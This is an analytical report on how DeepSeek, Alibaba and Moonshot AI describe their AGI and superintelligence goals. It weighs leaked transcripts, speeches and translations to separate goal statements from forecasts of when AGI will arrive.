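# AGI and superintelligence plans of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and how to compare their timelines

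## The three companies and the kinds of claim they make

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All three say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general cognitive ability. Alibaba names a further goal, artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence and, in Alibaba's usage, also improves itself. The three companies make different kinds of claim about timing. DeepSeek's founder has given an open-ended range of years, Alibaba has described a sequence of stages with dated plans for data centres, and Moonshot has stated a goal with no end point.

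### The companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, an engineer by training, co-founded in 2015 to trade shares with machine-learning models. The fund bought more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls took hold. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would go beyond investing and "explore the essence of AGI". A month later it set up DeepSeek as a separate research group under Liang, according to Lazarus's *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (2025), so the aim is older than any of the products. The company became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that it claimed could match American rivals at a fraction of the cost. Liang paid for most of the work himself until 2026, when he took outside money twice. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* puts the first round at about US$7.4 billion.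 The second raised roughly 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) at a valuation near $86 billion and reduced Liang's stake from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding*. He can still set the company's direction almost alone, so his personal remarks are better evidence about the firm than a chief executive's remarks usually are.

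Alibaba, by contrast, is a listed group, China's largest e-commerce company by market share, and also runs a cloud business. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, it recently reorganised itself into four units (e-commerce, AI cloud and computing, AI applications, and the rest), and in the September quarter of 2026 the cloud unit's revenue rose 53% on the year to 60.97 billion yuan, out of 271.52 billion for the group. Capital spending rose 60% in the same quarter and free cash flow was negative. Users had downloaded Alibaba's own Qwen models more than three billion times by August, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. When Eddie Wu, the chief executive, speaks about AI, his audience therefore includes cloud customers as well as shareholders who want to know what the spending is for.

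Moonshot AI is the smallest of the three. Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded it in Beijing in March 2023, and Yang, who received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, runs it. Its models and its chatbot are both called Kimi. Earlier in 2026, Yang said the Kimi team had around 300 people. In July the company released Kimi K3, then the largest model available to download. Moonshot has since closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and is preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and Tencent also invested in DeepSeek's second round. Alibaba therefore owns part of a competitor and has a financial interest in praising Moonshot's models.

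### The basic terms

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion of them. A model with more parameters needs more memory and processing, but the parameter count is a poor measure of ability. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has roughly the same number of parameters but scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, compared with 44 for K3. Moonshot credits most of the gain to extra training after the main run, according to *Moonshot AI lance le modèle d'IA « Kimi K3.1 Pro »*.

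An agent is such a model given tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and allowed to take many steps towards a task without a person approving each one. Compute is the processing power used to train models and run them for customers. These two uses compete for the same chips. Lin Junyang, who worked on Qwen at Alibaba, told a panel in 2026 that meeting delivery requirements already took up the vast majority of his team's compute, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

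An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The press often calls such models "open source", which is imprecise because a developer can publish the parameters and keep the training data private. A developer can also call a model open-weight before releasing its full weights, as Moonshot did when it launched K3.1 Pro with the full weights scheduled for release on 4 November.

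AGI is the least clearly defined of these terms. The chief executive of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, argues in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that it has no single authoritative meaning and that any discussion has to begin by defining it. Journalists mostly don't do this, and the descriptions they give differ. In a short item on DeepSeek's hiring plans, Semafor described AGI as AI that "exceeds human capabilities", which is closer to what Alibaba means by ASI. Al Bayan's *لا يحب الأضواء لكنه هز العالم*, an Arabic profile of Liang, describes it as AI that approaches or surpasses human ability over a wide range of intellectual tasks. Years could separate a system that approaches human ability from one that exceeds it, so readers can't tell which one a predicted date refers to unless the speaker defines AGI.

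### Continual learning and recursive self-improvement

At DeepSeek's fundraising meeting in the spring of 2026, an investor told Liang that the core problem of the moment was continual learning, "which abroad is called recursive improvement", although the two are different things.

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training. Present models mostly lack it. After release, a model can reread a long conversation or keep notes in a file, but its parameters stay fixed. Simply training it further on each new experience leads to catastrophic forgetting, where new material overwrites old. One speaker on the ChinaTalk panel said that people do not know how to do continual learning, or even whether it can be done.

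Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, in repeated cycles. A model with frozen parameters can take part by writing the code that trains its successor, while a model that learns continually might only learn something unrelated to AI research, such as one hospital's billing rules.

In the leaked transcript that The Low Down published as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang did not correct the investor's wording but answered as if he had been asked two questions. He said that nobody in the world had yet found a method for continual learning that really works, and that using AI to build the next AI was already very useful, though only in tandem with people. If the two ideas are treated as one, his answer contradicts itself. He does expect continual learning to speed up DeepSeek's own research,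 but that is a causal prediction and could turn out wrong.

### Five kinds of claim

Statements about AGI and ASI come in at least five kinds. The examples below are invented, and all belong to an imaginary company.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal statement | "We exist to build AGI." | Only a change of course by the company |
| Stage scheme | "First models that answer, then models that can run a shop, then AGI." | A later stage arriving before an earlier one |
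| Resource target | "We will operate two million chips by the end of 2031." | A count of the chips in January 2032 |
| Arrival forecast | "There is a 40% chance that by 2036 AI will do every desk job as well as a typical employee." | The state of AI in 2036, scored together with the forecaster's other probabilities |
| Catch-up forecast | "Chinese models will equal the best American ones at programming within two years." | The same programming tests, run on both groups two years later |

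One speech can contain several of these kinds of claim, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose the imaginary company announces its three stages and its two million chips in the same speech. Neither statement supports the headline "AGI by 2031", though hearing them together makes it tempting. The company can choose to buy two million chips, but they may not be enough to reach AGI.

A forecast of when Chinese developers will catch up with American ones doesn't imply a date for AGI without a further assumption about how close both will be to AGI at that point. They could draw level while both are still far short of AGI, or the Americans could reach it first with the Chinese still a few months behind. A goal statement doesn't even commit the speaker to thinking the goal is reachable, since many people found companies that are unlikely to succeed.

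### How far to trust the sources

The best source for the wording of a claim is a company's own release or a recording of a speech, because it identifies who made the claim and lets anyone check the words. How well we know what someone said has little to do with whether it is true, since chief executives have the most reason to sound ambitious at a launch event.

A full interview in translation comes next. It includes the questions as well as the answers, and usually keeps the qualifications. But the reader has to rely on the translator, and names sometimes get confused. Liang gave a long interview in 2024 to a Chinese outlet that Lazarus calls "Waves" and CNA calls "Anyong", while Al Bayan credits the parent publication, 36Kr. A reader could easily mistake this for three interviews in which Liang repeated himself.

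Leaked transcripts are less reliable than interviews, as the one from DeepSeek's fundraising meeting shows. It appeared on the Chinese internet in July as a PDF of unknown origin. The Low Down published selected questions and answers in English, with a disclaimer that Liang has not confirmed the recording and that the translation may contain errors. At least one passage looks garbled. An investor asks about a coding agent catching up to "the MILES/office level", and Liang replies about an "office" kind of target and a "MIS" kind. An editor's note explains MILES and MIS as DeepSeek's in-house training software, but that would be an odd target for a coding agent. "Office" and "MILES" or "MIS" may be mishearings of Opus and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic, but that is a guess.

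The transcript still has some value as evidence. About five weeks before the PDF began to circulate, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported on 18 June that Liang had repeatedly stressed the pursuit of AGI to investors the month before. The meetings and their main theme therefore have support from outside the document. The South China Morning Post, which ran that story, later treated the remarks as a genuine leak in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). Individual sentences in the transcript have no such support, so an argument that depends on Liang's exact wording is weak.

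Press paraphrase is the least reliable kind of claim. In one case, the emphasis shifted somewhere in the retelling. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026), which summarised a report by the Chinese site IT Home based on the circulated transcript, says Liang puts AGI research ahead of near-term revenue. The Chinese text of 新浪网's *DeepSeek梁文锋：没有想过做成下一个字节、下一个* (2026), a repost on the portal Sina, says AGI is the core goal but the company has been commercialising all along, which is why it has consumer and business users.

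News reports can get numbers wrong too. Kommersant's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд*, a Russian report that drew on a Singapore newspaper, valued DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding round at $19.37 billion, while other outlets put it at about $15 billion. At the exchange rate The Straits Times used in November, 100 billion yuan is S$19.3 billion, so someone most likely mistook Singapore dollars for US dollars.

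### What translation does to "achieve" and "certain"

Most of the original statements are in Chinese, and the translation of a few ordinary words can change the kind of claim they make. The usual Chinese verb for "achieve", *shíxiàn*, has no tense, and speakers often leave it to context whether they are describing a hope, a plan or a prediction. An English translator has to choose between "to achieve AGI", which states a goal, and "will achieve AGI", which forecasts an arrival, and both can be defensible. The Chinese reports of Liang's meeting are more cautious than either. *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人* (沈, 2026), a Hangzhou newspaper piece comparing Liang with the founder of DeepMind, quotes him as saying that DeepSeek works only on the main line *leading to* AGI. That wording leaves open whether anyone will reach it.

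"Certain" is even harder to interpret, because it can translate two different Chinese words. *Quèdìng* means "settled" or "definite" and in business talk often describes a low-risk bet, while *yídìng* can mean "certainly" or merely "a certain amount of". In The Low Down's translation, Liang is "quite certain" that DeepSeek needs AI to help build AGI, and he thinks AI can surpass humans "within a certain range". He also calls one of the two garbled targets "fairly certain" and the other "only a goal". If the word behind "fairly certain" is *quèdìng*, he may have meant that the engineering route is known, which is different from saying that success is highly probable, so the phrase doesn't support a percentage estimate.

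The English version of the same transcript may also confuse general intelligence with general agents, which is a subtler problem. The standard Chinese term for an AI agent, *zhìnéngtǐ*, is the word for intelligence, *zhìnéng*, with one syllable added. In English, Liang says that "general intelligence" becomes easy once continual learning works, and he complains that building it by hand today takes too much data and labour. In the same sentence as the first remark, he says that today's agents are limited because they cannot learn continually, and later in the meeting he recommends going all-in on a general-purpose agent. He may well have meant general agents throughout, in which case one of the boldest lines in the document is about a product category. Readers cannot tell without the Chinese recording.

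## DeepSeek: AGI first, through models that keep learning

Almost everything outsiders know about Liang's view of AGI comes from two interviews he gave to Waves, in 2023 and 2024, and a leaked meeting with investors in May 2026. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* noted in January 2025 that he had otherwise stayed mostly out of public view. The meeting contains by far the fullest version of his argument but is the hardest of the three sources to verify.

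### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), when High-Flyer named its new research group DeepSeek in 2023, it said the group would work on "real human-level artificial intelligence". The group's aims included reproducing ChatGPT but went beyond it.

By July 2024 DeepSeek had released V2, a model cheap enough to start a price war among Chinese developers, and the interviewer asked why the company did research but no applications. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, Liang answered that the destination is AGI and that selling cloud services is not the main goal. He said a company that wants applications can build on an existing design such as Meta's Llama, but one that wants AGI has to look for designs that get more out of limited resources. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about twice the compute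 of the best international ones because of weaker model structure and training, and perhaps twice again because they used data less efficiently, for a total of perhaps four times the compute.

When Waves asked how long AGI would take, Liang said "two, five, or ten years" and added that it would happen in our lifetimes. He did not say how likely each number was or what would count as AGI. The two-year mark passed in July 2026. In the same answer, he said that people inside DeepSeek disagreed on a roadmap and that the company had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images or sound as well as text), and natural language. He liked mathematics and code as testing grounds because, as in Go, a system can check its own results and so teach itself. He left open whether contact with the human world would also be necessary.

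Two years later he was much surer of the route, and told investors that the road to AGI was fairly clear. He now treated multimodality as only a component, comparable to search, that DeepSeek would build because users want it. Language models were now the first step, on which all later steps depend. He no longer gave a range of years for reaching AGI.

### How far to trust the leaked transcript

The PDF spread on the evening of 22 July, according to *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. Huxiu published the text the next morning in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), which has the best description of the file. The file is dated 20 May. Someone ran the audio through speech recognition and had an AI system tidy the result, without separating the speakers. Huxiu had no recording to check it against and warned that names, figures and wording could be wrong. The full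 version on the financial site Gelonghui names the speaker above every passage, so somebody probably identified the speakers afterwards.

The strongest support comes from the newspaper National Business Daily. Its reporters 李 and 温 (2026) obtained the transcript for *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* and checked with an unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. This is good evidence for the meeting and the gist of what Liang said, but weaker evidence for any particular sentence, because the meeting lasted three hours and 44 minutes, the text runs to 34,000 characters, and two months had passed since the meeting. DeepSeek itself had not confirmed the document when Feng wrote about it on 26 July.

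The transcript's passage on video generation does have separate support. In it, Liang calls video generation a good business that DeepSeek will leave alone because it is not on the path to intelligence. In June, before the leak, a source told Jiang that Liang had said at the meeting that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else.

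The many Chinese versions are not independent sources. In Liang's ordered list of steps, both National Business Daily and Gelonghui print a nonsense phrase meaning roughly "solve learning to go and learn" where he must have said "continual learning". Two people transcribing the same recording separately would be unlikely to make that same mistake, so both texts almost certainly come from one file.

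Some Chinese commentators suspected that investors had leaked Liang's remarks to promote DeepSeek's next funding round, according to HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司*. If so, the leak went badly at first. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported within days that the company had told backers of a pause. The moderator had asked investors at the meeting not to pass on figures or record the screen, so Liang had some reason to think he was speaking privately, though he was speaking to people from whom he was raising money.

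The Chinese text clears up several doubts about the English version from Momentum Works (2026), the firm that publishes The Low Down. "Certain" translates *quèdìng*, both where Liang says DeepSeek needs AI's help to reach AGI and where he discusses the target for a coding agent. Another investor asks whether the next model should be measured against "O4.7". Anthropic has a model called Opus 4.7, so the guess that "Office" was a mishearing of Opus now seems more likely.

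Other differences matter more for his argument. In English, Liang says that general intelligence "follows easily" from continual learning, while in Chinese he says it may *perhaps* become easy. Momentum Works published only selected questions and answers, so it also leaves out Liang's two-and-a-half-hour opening talk, which contains the roadmap, and the only exchange in which someone asks him directly how long AGI will take.

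That question came through the chat window, together with a second one about whether Chinese hardware could catch up in the same time. Liang said Chinese models should be about level with foreign ones in a year or two, and could perhaps replace them as early as 2026. Chinese hardware would need several years. He gave no date for AGI, and said that catching up with foreign models would not yet amount to it, since in his view AGI must at least be able to learn continually.

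### The argument from agents to AGI

Liang describes the development of AI as a staircase with language models at the bottom. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, was the step of 2025, and agents are the step of 2026. The next steps are continual learning, models that develop their own successors, and finally embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots. Each step uses the ones below it, so he thinks no step is wasted.

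He begins by claiming that present models already do better than people when given a clearly described problem, complete instructions and the full context. But nobody can supply the full context. His example is an office worker who hears "ask Xiao Wang to come over". Someone who has spent two months at the company knows who Xiao Wang is and where to find him. An AI model needs to be told Xiao Wang's position, where he sits, how to look for him and what to bear in mind when doing so. A workplace depends on thousands of such facts, and writing them all down is not realistic.

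For this reason he expects agents to reach a ceiling before they can replace an employee. He thinks chain of thought has already reached one, since it took models past the best humans at olympiad mathematics and programming but didn't produce AGI. Models still can't spend the two months on the job learning, as a new employee does. A model that could would be able to take over the employee's work.

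Nobody has a working method for continual learning yet, though Liang says DeepSeek has many promising ideas. On the panel translated by ChinaTalk, Yao Shunyu of Tencent wondered whether it can be done at all. Liang is sure it can, but says finding a way will take time. He offers little support for this beyond the number of approaches and the amount of research under way. He does make the useful point that continual learning is a problem, not a technology. Several techniques may each solve part of it, so there may be no single breakthrough.

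He says DeepSeek first wants a new model to be useful to its own staff, so that they can build the next version faster. He admits that this is an odd way to run a company, but says many of his colleagues believe it is the quickest route to AGI. For now, the models can help only by working alongside people. Once they can learn continually, he expects them to be able to do everything humans can do, including the research for the next model.

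An investor asked whether this meant a process with no critical point. Liang agreed, but said it would be non-linear. A process can be both. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and help from AI makes each later generation take 10% less time than the one before. The seventh generation after the first then takes 12 × 0.9⁷ months, or a little under six, so the pace has doubled without a sudden jump at any generation. This assumes that the help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. If each advance is also harder to find than the last, the two effects can cancel out and leave the pace unchanged.

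Liang uses the word "singularity" for the stage at which models develop their successors, but he adds almost at once that people use the term out of habit and that he expects a continuous and possibly long process. The condensed Chinese versions leave out this qualification. 李 and 温 keep the word "singularity" in that passage, and 凤凰网科技 reduces the whole roadmap to a list of stages joined by arrows, with the singularity among them. Readers of either could easily think that Liang predicts a sudden takeoff.

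He puts robots last because he wants to take the easy route. Building them now would be exhausting work for people, but once models can do research, they could do most of that work. He also thinks the company may end up building robots, because ordinary people need food, housing and care in old age more than they need a computer.

This leaves it unclear where AGI begins. At one point Liang calls the whole staircase, robots included, "what we call AGI". Later he says that, leaving robots aside, he wants AGI to help develop the next version of the model. An AI system could meet the second standard many years before one meets the first. He told the investors that DeepSeek can have AGI as a goal even though people define it differently, which is true, but the ambiguity makes any date hard to interpret. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leak, points out that in four hours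 nobody raised the dangers of AGI, although Liang was describing models that design their own successors.

### Would general intelligence follow?

DeepSeek's plan depends most on the step from continual learning to general intelligence, which is also the step with the least support. The Chinese phrase in Liang's best-known answer is *tōngyòng zhìnéng*, "general intelligence", so the English translators did not mistranslate "agents" as "intelligence". But he may well have been talking about *jùshēn zhìnéng*, embodied intelligence. The investor asked why continual learning came first and whether DeepSeek would *also* build the other thing later. That would be a strange question about general intelligence, the company's declared purpose, but a natural one about robots. Liang answered that doing it by hand now would be tiring and bitter work, which closely matches what he had said about robots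 in his opening talk. This reading is a guess from context, and a recording could prove it wrong.

The argument doesn't depend on that answer, because Liang separately says in the opening talk that a model able to learn continually can do everything people can do. ChinaTalk reads him as believing in an "inevitable causal relationship" between learning and general intelligence. That reading overstates his view, since he calls the order of steps a conjecture and says other people's roadmaps aren't wrong, but even the weaker claim has problems.

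The example of Xiao Wang doesn't fully support Liang's argument. A new employee becomes useful in two months because she arrives with decades of experience and already knows how to judge a situation, plan her work and notice her own mistakes. She learns mostly local knowledge in the office. A model could become very good at learning local knowledge and still be unable to master a kind of work it wasn't trained for.

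Liang's own account of the field's history is another reason for doubt. He says chain of thought took models beyond the best humans in some subjects but fell short of AGI, and he expects agents to fall short too. If this pattern holds, continual learning may also be a useful step that falls short. He told the meeting that AGI consists of many things, and that the model is only one of them.

The best reply is that continual learning could speed up the research that leads to general intelligence, even if it isn't enough by itself. Whatever else is missing, a laboratory should find it sooner with AI assistants that work around the clock and remember every failed experiment. This step may also differ from the earlier ones. A model with fixed parameters depends on what people give it, first as training data and then as context. Learning from its own results would weaken that dependence, at least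 in fields where results can be checked. Liang used his old comparison with Go to make a similar point to the investors. He reminded them that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had played a move no human had ever seen, and he took this as evidence that AI can go beyond what people already know.

In that form the argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI has good judgement about which experiments are worth running and that there are enough chips to run them. When an investor raised the question of judgement, Liang said that AI already has taste and intuition, and that anyone can see this by asking it for an essay. But a good essay is poor evidence that an AI can choose a research direction, because feedback on research may take months and most ideas fail. An AI researcher would also be limited by the shortage of compute that, according to Liang, gives DeepSeek's researchers fewer chances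 to experiment than their American counterparts.

DeepSeek's approach to continual learning also makes its progress hard to judge from outside. An investor asked Liang how to divide researchers between continual learning, which is unsolved, and coding agents, where the target is clearer. Liang said the unsolved problem needed hardly any resources. (The transcript has "CoT", for chain of thought, here, but the question was about continual learning.) He said it takes few chips and no standing team, only many people who keep thinking about it. He called it a lucky dip, because anyone might find something and nobody can predict who will. Meanwhile, about half of the core researchers were labelling data for the current generation of models. This division of work is sensible if what's missing is an idea, but it also means that outsiders can't take a bigger budget or a hiring spree as a sign that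 DeepSeek is closer to finding it.

### Funding, control and a possible listing

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. By the summer of 2026 it had raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside round, and according to Jiang about 20 billion of that came from Liang himself. Liang was the largest backer, and founders rarely put up so much of the money in such a round. His investment is stronger evidence than any interview that he means what he says about AGI, but it doesn't show whether continual learning will work.

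Jiang's source valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion) after the investment, while HK01 reported about 350 billion. The difference equals the size of the round, so HK01's figure is probably the valuation before the investment.

Liang told the investors that the money was for keeping the team stable, the only interest on which DeepSeek could not compromise. He said losing people was the company's greatest risk, and that the funding round had reduced it considerably because employees now held valuable share options. If nobody left, he said, DeepSeek would certainly achieve AGI, and setbacks would only delay it. This is the boldest promise in the transcript, but he also admitted that nobody has a working method for the next step. A stable team can spend longer looking for one, but that doesn't guarantee that one exists.

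Most of the rest was to go on chips. He said he would be delighted to spend everything within six months but doubted he could find enough chips at a reasonable price. He was also starting to change how the company worked. DeepSeek had tried to keep assigned projects to less than half of each employee's time and leave the remainder for research they chose themselves. As it grew, some departments would need a proper hierarchy, while others would stay loose.

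Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* reported on 15 July that DeepSeek was already seeking a second round of funding, at a valuation of $71 billion before the investment, according to HK01. The pause came ten days later, but the company went on to raise roughly 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), and the round closed at $86 billion, the sum of the earlier valuation and the new money. The figures also suggest that Liang did not repeat his earlier purchase. If a shareholder with 81.65% buys nothing while the company grows from $71 billion to $86 billion by issuing new shares, his stake falls to 67.4%, which is the figure reported in the press. Liang still has a comfortable majority, but other investors are now funding a larger share of DeepSeek's work towards AGI.

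Those people will eventually want a return, and HK01 reported that DeepSeek was preparing a stock-market listing and could file by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. When one investor asked how Liang would balance pure research against the demands of public shareholders, Liang thought he could do both. He said that products for consumers and businesses were by-products of the work on AGI, and that in 2025 users had come without much effort from DeepSeek and then stayed. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon, and thought the seeds were worth picking up along the way.

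He tentatively estimated that business customers might bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026, and that about $1 billion a year would cover all the company's costs, including research. If technical progress stopped altogether, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling access to its existing models, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company. For now, he considered a complete turn to commerce a very remote prospect.

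## Alibaba: three stages to superintelligence

Alibaba's view of superintelligence is much easier to document than DeepSeek's because Eddie Wu presented it publicly. In his keynote on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, the cloud business's annual event in Hangzhou, he described a path from today's AI to ASI. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has a full English transcript. Afra Wang's essay *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) includes a shorter translation, and the two versions agree on the main points.

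### AGI as a starting point

Wu defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities and said that achieving it "now appears inevitable". *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李, 2025) gives the Chinese phrase as *quèdìngxìng shìjiàn*, "a certain event", which shares the word *quèdìng* with Liang's remarks. The article also puts "already" before the phrase, and "AGI is already a certainty" could be misread as "AGI is already here". Calling AGI inevitable doesn't imply a date for its arrival. As evidence, Wu said that over the previous three years AI had risen from high-school level to PhD level and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is good evidence of rapid progress in examinations, but it doesn't show that AI must come to match humans in everything else.

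He said the goal of AGI is to free people from 80% of routine work so they can focus on creating and exploring. Zhang (2025), in *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*, reported this as a prediction that AGI could automate as much as 80% of existing jobs, which is a much bigger claim. If half of an accountant's week is routine, automating 80% of that half would remove 40% of her work, but she would still have a job.

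Wu saw AGI as only a beginning and expected AI to progress to ASI. He imagined "super scientists" and "super engineers" working on medicine, new materials, clean energy and even interstellar travel.

It is less clear whether he was setting a goal for Alibaba or describing where he thinks AI as a whole is heading. In the English transcript, he says that AI will move toward ASI and that Alibaba's investment can help to "welcome the era of ASI". The press coverage states the goal more explicitly. 李 calls ASI Alibaba's *zhōngjí mùbiāo*, or "ultimate goal", a phrase that appears in neither English version of the speech, and KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) presents ASI, rather than AGI, as the cloud unit's development strategy.

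### The three stages

Wu called the first stage the "emergence of intelligence" and summed it up as learning from humans. The internet had turned nearly all human knowledge into digital text, and large models trained on that text learned to hold a conversation, understand what people want and reason in several steps.

In the second stage, "autonomous action", AI assists humans by breaking a goal they set into smaller tasks and using tools to carry them out. Wu said, "This is the stage we are in today." He admitted that current agents are early in this stage and mostly handle short, standardised tasks. Longer tasks depend on programming ability, because an agent that can write software can build whatever tool it lacks. He called better programming a necessary step towards AGI and said that agents able to program on their own could in theory solve infinitely complex problems. That claim goes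 too far, because being able to write any program doesn't mean an agent knows which program to write, or whether the result is what the customer needed.

The third stage, "self-iteration", is where AI surpasses humans. Wu argued that as agents spread through factories, shops and laboratories in the second stage, they come into contact with most of the world's data, which prepares them to improve themselves. He said the third stage requires raw data from the physical world and self-learning.

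On data, he argued that AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and programming because people created those fields and recorded them in text. In other fields, he said, it mostly gets summaries that people have already made. He gave the example of a car company head planning next year's model, who relies on surveys and internal discussions about which features to keep. He said an AI with access to all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a far better car than any number of meetings could. He compared this to self-driving software, which moved from rules written by engineers to learning directly from sensor data.

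The example is weaker than it looks. Data from existing cars can show how people brake and which buttons they never press, but it shows much less about what they would pay for in a car that doesn't exist yet. A survey may be a more direct way to learn that.

Wu's claim that self-improvement requires physical data is also questionable. An AI system that does AI research mainly needs program code, training results and test scores, all of which are already on a computer, so it might improve its successor without seeing data from a car. Wu may be right that AI needs physical data to surpass people at car design or medicine, but that doesn't mean every form of self-iteration requires it. A year later, Alibaba claimed that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent a month improving itself, though that model was still in Wu's second stage.

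Wu's account of self-learning combines two ideas that Liang keeps apart, recursive self-improvement and continual learning. Wu first describes models that build their own training systems, improve the flow of data and upgrade their own designs. He then describes continual learning, in which every interaction slightly adjusts the model's parameters. Liang considers continual learning unsolved. Wu says future models will be capable of it, but doesn't discuss how a model could keep changing without forgetting what it knew.

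Liang leaves robots until last, whereas Wu thinks AI needs broad contact with the physical world before it can surpass people. If Liang is right, a company could get most of the way with language models and a good research team. Wu's route favours a company with customers in many industries, such as Alibaba.

### The second version, and whether Alibaba claimed AGI

On 7 November 2025 Wu gave a shorter speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Zhang (2025) printed an edited English transcript in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, where the stages have partly new names.

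| Stage | Hangzhou, September 2025 | Wuzhen, November 2025 | Description in both speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence of intelligence | Emergence of intelligence | Learning from humans |
| 2 | Autonomous action | Transition towards AGI | Assisting humans |
| 3 | Self-iteration | Realisation of ASI | Surpassing humans |

In her report above the transcript, Zhang shortened the new second stage to "AGI" and paraphrased Wu as saying that AGI was no longer just a concept but a present reality. In the transcript, Wu calls the second stage the *transition* toward AGI and says that "we are now at its very beginning". The Chinese phrase that 李 reported from Hangzhou describes AGI as certain to come, so it doesn't support a claim to have AGI either. Alibaba therefore doesn't belong among the companies that say they have already built AGI.

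In his Hangzhou speech, Wu had not said which stage would include AGI. He called programming ability a step on the way to AGI while discussing the second stage, so he evidently didn't think AI had reached it yet. But TechNode (2025) put general intelligence first in its summary of the roadmap, followed by autonomous action and then self-iterating systems. This was probably because Wu said the first-stage models had "generalized intelligence", meaning that they can handle tasks they haven't seen before. Depending on which report they read, people could think that AGI had been reached some time ago, had just been reached or was still to come.

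Wu also sounded more cautious in Wuzhen in November, where he said that AI surpassing humans "remains far in the future". In September he had said the path to ASI was becoming clearer. The two statements are compatible, since a clear path can still be long. The Wuzhen remark is the closest he came in either speech to saying when ASI might arrive.

In Wuzhen, Wu said he was confident that China could meet the 2035 goal set by its State Council, the national cabinet, for AI to have reshaped the country's economy and society. This was the one date he endorsed there. The goal concerns the use of AI throughout the economy, and in a note to her essay, Afra Wang quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who observes that the policy document doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes. China could meet the goal with better versions of today's systems, so Wu's confidence in it isn't a forecast for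 AGI.

### Dates for money and electricity

Wu gave no start or end dates for the three stages in either speech, and no test for deciding when a stage has ended. He did give figures for infrastructure. In Hangzhou, he said Alibaba was carrying out a three-year plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure and would add to it. He also expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

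Growing tenfold in ten years means growing by about 26% a year. Wu gave no figure for 2022, so outsiders can't convert the multiple into an amount of electricity. The multiple is also only a loose guide to computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same energy. We can't infer from the choice of 2032 when Wu expects ASI. He called the energy figure part of Alibaba's long-term planning, and companies that build sites needing a lot of power have to plan years ahead whatever they think about superintelligence.

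Alibaba's spending has run ahead of schedule. In *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, 王 (2026) counted more than 244 billion yuan of capital spending in the six quarters to September 2026, about 64% of the three-year, 380 billion yuan budget in half the time. At that average pace, the budget would run out in the summer of 2027, well before the three years end. These figures slightly overstate Alibaba's progress, because 王 compares the whole group's capital spending with a budget meant for AI. Alibaba has since said that it will spend far more than the original sum over a longer period. In August 2026 it also launched a $10 billion share sale, and The Straits Times reported that the proceeds were for computing infrastructure and AI data centres.

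### September 2026: intelligence as a commodity

A year after the ASI speech, Wu spoke at the Apsara Conference again, this time about intelligence becoming a commodity sold at scale. Beijing Business Today's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) compares this with his 2025 message that AGI was only the first step toward ASI.

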